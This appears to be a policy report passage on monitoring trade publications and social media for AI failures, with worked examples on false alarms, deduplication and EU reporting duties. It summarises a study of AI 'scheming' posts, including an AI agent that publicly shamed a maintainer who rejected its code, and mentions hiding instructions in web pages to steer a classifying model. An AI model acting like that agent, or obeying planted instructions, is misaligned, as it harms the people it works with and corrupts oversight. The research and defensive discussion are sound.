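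But those figures come from looking up each known event afterwards. When Barboza and colleagues went through a month of alerts from six of the systems without that hindsight, only 21 of the 788 alerts were the first timely report of a real event. The rest, about 97%, were no use as early warnings because they were duplicates, late or about something else, though duplicates are quicker to dismiss than false stories.

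Counting articles works much less well than reading them. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) looked for sudden rises in flu reports in HealthMap and EIOS across 24 countries and compared them with laboratory data. The rises revealed 73.5% of 238 outbreaks, but only 9.2% within two weeks of the start. Seasonal flu is a hard test because journalists have little reason to report the first cases of something that happens every year. They may have as little reason to report invented citations in court filings now that these are routine, so an alarm triggered by a surge in articles about an AI product would probably go off too late.

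#### A short list of sources or a long one

The most useful study for planning a search comes from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using EIOS over two weeks in July 2023. The officer on duty screened articles from 56 sources the team had chosen, while an evaluator screened more than 1,000 sources. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

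| | 56 chosen sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals found on the day of screening | 15 | 16 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | About 2,200 |

The long list found one more signal and typically found signals half a day sooner. Checking the articles from the short list would take about an hour each working day at 30 seconds an article, while the long list would take about 30 hours. The other four signals came from channels closed to the public, such as the EU's early warning system for governments and the team's own mailbox.

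The comparison counts only signals that the team reported. An outbreak that both lists missed does not appear in the figures, so the true share found was probably lower.

By December 2023, only 35 of the 56 chosen sources were still supplying articles. EIOS had marked five of the missing sources as inactive, but the other 16 had stopped without any such warning. The team also found it hard to tell whether its work made a difference. Two of its six officers agreed that the signals led to public health action, two disagreed and two were neutral, partly because they had different ideas of what counts as action. Over about six months, 27 of the team's 223 signals (12%) reached the weekly conference of German health authorities.

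### AI misbehaviour in posts on X

*Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 project from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, applied similar methods to AI. It looked for cases of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. People who catch a chatbot or coding agent doing this often post a screenshot on X, so the researchers collected posts from the five months between October 2025 and March 2026 and narrowed them down in stages.

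| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that match the search terms and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considers possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts in which a stronger model finds clear evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The project's headline figure of 183,420 transcripts is the number that passed the first filter, out of almost 3.4 million posts. The first model was instructed to keep any borderline post, and the second to choose the lower score whenever the score was in doubt. This division is sensible because a cheap model can read every post and the expensive one has to read only those that remain.

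To test the second stage, two experts scored 52 posts from 0 to 9. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.77 agreement with their combined score. This is a good result, but the comparison slightly favours the model because a combined score is less erratic than one person's. The test was also small and did not measure how many real incidents the search terms or the first filter had missed.

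Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest passing mark, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the account somewhat doubtful. The highest-scoring incident involved an AI agent that had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer.

The researchers chose X partly because many people who use AI in their work post there. For software, social media may well give earlier warnings than any trade magazine. Doctors, lawyers and bankers are much less free to post screenshots of their work, so AI failures in their fields are more likely to become public through a reporter who can protect a source.

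### A search of the trade press, step by step

A regulator or developer could build a search from the same parts. Suppose a British pharmacy magazine reports that a hospital's dosing software, here called DoseWell, recommended ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. A pharmacist stopped the order, so nobody was hurt. The article never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

#### Choosing the sources

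The list should cover each profession and country separately and include official records where they exist. The table is a starting point for English-language sources.

| Profession | Trade titles | Records to search directly |
|---|---|---|
| Law | *Law360*, Bloomberg Law, *ABA Journal* (US); *Law Society Gazette* (England and Wales); *Law Society Journal* (Australia) | Court orders and opposing lawyers' filings |
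| Medicine | STAT, Fierce Healthcare, MassDevice (US); *Pulse* (UK) | Device reports, recalls and regulators' safety notices |
| Public relations | Press Gazette (UK); *O'Dwyer's* (US); *PRWeek* (both) | Newspapers' corrections and removal notices |
| Finance | *American Banker*, *Insurance Journal*, PYMNTS (US); *Accounting Times* (Australia) | Regulators' enforcement notices |

In law, searches should start with court records, since a search for the right phrases could have found Mata v. Avianca weeks before the press did. Official records also contained the TruDi reports and the 20 trading errors that Gupta and colleagues describe. The OECD has reached a similar conclusion and plans to add court rulings and supervisors' decisions to its monitor.

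Trade publications matter most where no such record exists. That includes nearly everything in public relations, the prediction tools that health insurers use, and near misses like the one at the pharmacist's hospital.

The German study suggests that a few dozen good titles could be enough. However, several outlets usually cover an outbreak, so an agency that misses one article will see another, while a trade exclusive may appear in only one place. Each missing title therefore matters more in a search of trade publications.

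The language of the search also matters. Ganser and colleagues found few HealthMap reports from 12 of their 24 countries, and HealthMap did not search in the official language of any of those 12. Someone who works in the profession should translate the search terms, because a dictionary will not list, for example, the names German pharmacists use for their dosing software.

#### Access and retrieval

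An ordinary subscription often lets a person read articles but forbids automatic downloading, so a regulator or developer needs a licence that covers both. Some publishers sell such licences directly, and commercial news archives such as Factiva and LexisNexis include many trade titles.

For each product, the search should use its current and former names, its maker and, if known, the AI model inside it, much as EMA uses synonyms for a drug. It should also include words for what went wrong, such as "wrong dose", "withdrawn" or "switched off". The search would then find the DoseWell article, even though it does not mention AI. A general search for unfamiliar products is still needed, because the most valuable warning may concern one that is not on the list.

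#### Classification and false alarms

Software then has to identify the articles that describe a failure. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 articles do, and that the software flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and discards 98% of the others (its specificity). The 1% share of relevant articles is at the lower end of the real rate in AIM.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 20 | About 29 |
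| Discarded | 1 | About 970 | About 971 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The software flags 9 of the 10 articles that report AI failures, but it also flags about 20 of the 990 that don't. More than two-thirds of its alerts are therefore false, even though it classifies about 98% of the articles correctly. Epic's sepsis model also produced many false alerts, because most hospital patients do not have sepsis.

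Small changes in these figures can greatly change the share of alerts that are correct. If only one article in 1,000 were relevant, there would still be about 20 false alerts, and only about 4% of alerts would be correct. Raising the specificity to 99.5% in the original example would cut the false alerts to five, and 64% of alerts would then be correct. Perfect sensitivity would add just one more true alert, though it could be for the most important story of the month.

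Adding a second, stricter model to check the alerts is probably the cheapest improvement. If it kept 95% of the true alerts and removed 90% of the false ones, about nine true and two false alerts would remain. But this works only if the two models make different mistakes. If both misclassify opinion columns about imaginary failures as real reports, the second will remove far fewer false alerts.

Relevant articles that the software discards are also hard to notice. A reviewer who read 100 of the 971 discarded articles would have only about a 10% chance of finding the relevant one. A better test is to give the software old articles about known failures and see which ones it rejects. *Pulse*'s story about the faulty heart-risk calculator would be a good choice, because software that looks for articles about AI could easily discard it.

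#### Extracting the details and linking the cases

For each remaining article, a language model can fill in a form with the product, its version and maker, the organisation using it, the date, the error, its cause, the harm and the source of each claim. It should cite the sentence that supports each answer and leave a field blank if the article does not give the information. For DoseWell, the form would record a tenfold dosing error and a near miss, but the software version and the cause would be blank.

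The next step is to check whether the failure is already known. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, developed using 3,805 reports of 815 incidents from the AIID. The software compares texts much as AIM does when it looks for duplicates, but an editor picks the right match from a ranking of known incidents. Using the full text as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points, which is another reason to pay for access instead of relying on headlines.

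Merging similar articles can hide an early warning. If a second hospital reports a tenfold dosing error from DoseWell, its article will look almost identical to the first, and the software may treat them as one event, even though the second case is the one that suggests the product is at fault. *Scheming in the wild* ran a similar risk by merging similar posts about the same product and type of behaviour if they appeared within 60 days of each other. It is safer to merge articles only if they describe the same event at the same organisation, and to list separate events together under the product's name.

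After linking the cases, reviewers have to look for a primary record, such as a safety notice or a court filing. If one exists, it becomes the main evidence, but the case entry should still show that a trade article led to it, so that reviewers can later tell which subscriptions were worth the money.

#### Review, alerts and feedback

A person who knows the profession should read every case before an alert goes out. A hospital pharmacist, for example, would know whether a tenfold dosing error is more likely to come from the software or from someone typing the wrong units. The reviewer can then dismiss the report, keep it on file, ask the people involved privately or send an alert, which needs stronger evidence than a private question.

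The DoseWell alert should go to the manufacturer, the medicines and devices regulator, and other hospitals that use the software. It should separate what is known from what is not. Deadlines also help, and the EMA's limits of one day for screening and seven days for a serious case seem reasonable.

Writing the alerts may take more effort than finding the stories. The German officers rated EIOS highly for detecting signals but poorly for documenting and reporting them. Copying information into their daily reports took a lot of time.

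Finally, recipients should report what they found and whether they changed anything. Their answers need to go into the existing record to avoid duplicates. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes how drug companies filled the EU's database with duplicates by downloading case reports, tidying them up and submitting them again without any new safety information. The system should also raise a warning when a source has supplied nothing for a few weeks.

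### What regulators could do with the results

Regulators' main advantage over journalists is that they can demand records. If a lender's AI tool is said to reject creditworthy applicants, a bank supervisor can order the lender to hand over the files, while a journalist has to persuade someone to leak them.

A regulator can also compare firms. Suppose ten banks use the same credit tool and a trade newsletter reports a problem at one of them. The regulator could ask all ten for their rejection rates before and after the last software update. No single bank could make this comparison, and the vendor might not want to. If the rate jumped at eight of them in the same week, the tool is the likely cause. If it jumped at only one, that bank may have set the tool up badly.

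Regulators can use these powers only within their own remits. A medical device regulator may have no authority over insurers' software, and bar associations and courts can discipline a lawyer but cannot inspect a chatbot. An agency that finds a story outside its remit needs an agreed way to pass it on, or the search will produce alerts that nobody can use.

### What developers could do with the results

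AI developers can often see what their software did. If a legal newspaper prints the name of an invented case, the chatbot's developer may be able to search its logs for that name, find the conversation, and learn what the lawyer asked and which version of the model was used. The developer can then change the product and rerun the request to check that the change works.

However, developers can search only the logs they have kept. The press reported Mata v. Avianca 87 days after the lawyers filed their brief, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the relevant ones. Privacy promises to customers may also prevent a search. And a developer whose model runs inside DoseWell might see only that requests came from the vendor, not which hospital sent them.

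#### The duty to review media reports

Some developers have already promised to check news reports. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter (reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*) applies to the most capable models. Under Measure 9.1, signatories will review "police and media reports", social media posts, research papers and incident databases to identify serious incidents. They must also tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents to them or to the authorities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) likewise describes monitoring such outside sources as a requirement for signatories.

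The measure does not mention trade publications or specify which media to search, in which languages or how often. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar complaint about the wider monitoring duties in the Act and the code, which require companies to analyse data without specifying a method. A signatory could probably satisfy the wording by searching national newspapers daily for its own name. Companies may be doing much more than this, but none appears to have published a list of the publications it searches or the incidents it has found that way.

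The duty also covers only serious incidents. A fatal dosing error would count, but the near miss at the pharmacist's hospital would not, and few invented citations or fake experts would qualify. The code does ask companies to include related near misses when they report a serious incident.

Once a company knows that its model was involved, it must send a first report to the EU's AI Office, with deadlines ranging from 2 to 15 days. These closely follow the deadlines in Article 73, with an added 5-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.

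This gives companies a reason to search less often, because a company that seldom searches will usually find out later and so start its clock later. An article that names DoseWell but not the model inside it might not start the clock until someone connects the two. The European drug rules leave less room for delay because EMA's contractor has to search every weekday and screen the results within a day. The clock starts when the contractor has the minimum information for a valid report. A fixed search schedule in the code would have much the same effect.

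### Copyright and paywalls

Copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it. EMA's contractor therefore writes its own account of each case and cites the article, never copying its text or images. The agency does not pass on copies, so a national regulator or company that wants to read the article must get its own. If the full text does not arrive in time, the contractor files a report based on the abstract and updates it later.

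The same rules would suit trade publications. EU law also allows computer analysis of texts that the user can lawfully access, but commercial publishers can opt out for most purposes, so a licence is safer. A small newsletter could still lose subscribers if the agency's alerts gave away every exclusive, even in the agency's own words. The agency should at least name the publication and link to it, and paying for several subscriptions would do more to keep the newsletter in business.

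### Manipulation by competitors

If a search can trigger official inquiries, some people will have a reason to manipulate it. A rival of DoseWell could offer the pharmacy magazine an article by a supposed clinical expert, or send the same complaint to ten websites, hoping the software would count it as ten reports. Someone could also hide instructions in a web page telling a language model to treat the article as urgent or to ignore it.

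Reviewers can remove most of the benefit of flooding the trade press with articles by counting separate origins instead of articles. They should also note who wrote each piece, who paid for it and who sells a competing product. *Scheming in the wild* had the same problem with forged screenshots, and used a model instructed to mark down promotional posts, jokes and scams. It also treated links to chats on the developer's own website as more trustworthy, because users cannot edit those chats. The equivalent for a trade story is a document from its original source, such as a hospital's incident form.

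A competitor could still report a real fault. A self-interested tip can be true, and the competitor's engineers may understand the product better than anyone else outside the company that makes it.

### Frightened sources

If a regulator visits a hospital two days after a magazine quotes one of the hospital's pharmacists, other pharmacists will notice and may stop talking to reporters. The regulator would then stop hearing about near misses that no official scheme collects.

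Wei and Heim describe a general conflict between learning from failures and punishing them. People will not volunteer information to an authority that may fine them for it, so safety-critical industries rarely use one system for both. A regulator could promise not to penalize anyone on the basis of a near miss reported in a trade publication, and keep its enforcement work separate. It could also ask every hospital that uses DoseWell the same question. This would protect the source and produce better evidence.

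Developers could do even more damage, because the logs that reveal a fault may also reveal which customer, or even which employee, showed the conversation to a reporter. A company that searches its logs because of a press story should forbid staff to look for the source. The EU code treats retaliation against a developer's own workers for reporting certain risks to the authorities as a sign of a poor safety culture, but this does not protect a hospital pharmacist who talks to a magazine.

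### Cost

Reviewers' time would probably cost more than the software. If the 1,000 articles in the false-alarm example arrived in one day, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 29 alerts would need almost five hours. The nine true alerts might concern three failures, and tracing each failure could take another few hours. A small team could probably manage this, but covering several times as many titles would require several times as many people unless the software improved.

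Sharing the work would make it much cheaper. Every developer that signs the EU code has to review the media, and they would all be reading the same articles, as drug companies did before EMA took over part of the search. A single service could monitor a few hundred AI products in the main professions and send the results to everyone concerned. Its budget would limit which products it could cover, as EMA's does. EMA favours substances that many companies sell. A similar rule for AI would favour widely used products, but might overlook a dangerous tool with few customers.

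### Whether mandatory reporting would be a better investment

Critics could reasonably argue that the money should go to mandatory reporting instead. A company's report can include logs, software versions and the number of people affected, which a trade article almost never does. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, have reporting systems beyond independent incident databases. They also doubt that such databases contain enough information for people to learn much about safety from them.

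But mandatory reporting has not made other sources unnecessary in those industries. Drug companies have to report side effects, and the EU still requires a search of the literature. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that the American aviation regulator's reporting systems receive 91% of cases. At least ten other systems add reports to the main one. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

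A company also cannot report a failure it doesn't know about. If the pharmacist catches DoseWell's error and tells only a magazine, the vendor may learn of it from the article. Trade stories can also expose companies that break reporting rules. A regulator that reads about a serious incident and finds no matching report in its files has good reason to ask the company why.

The best source to invest in probably depends on the profession. Bank supervisors already receive confidential reports of operational losses, so they might learn more by adding a question about whether AI was involved than by reading newsletters. The bodies that discipline lawyers have no comparable reports, and the new AI laws won't provide any, but they can search court orders at little cost. Public relations has no regulator and no public record, so a subscription to the trade press may be the only practical option.
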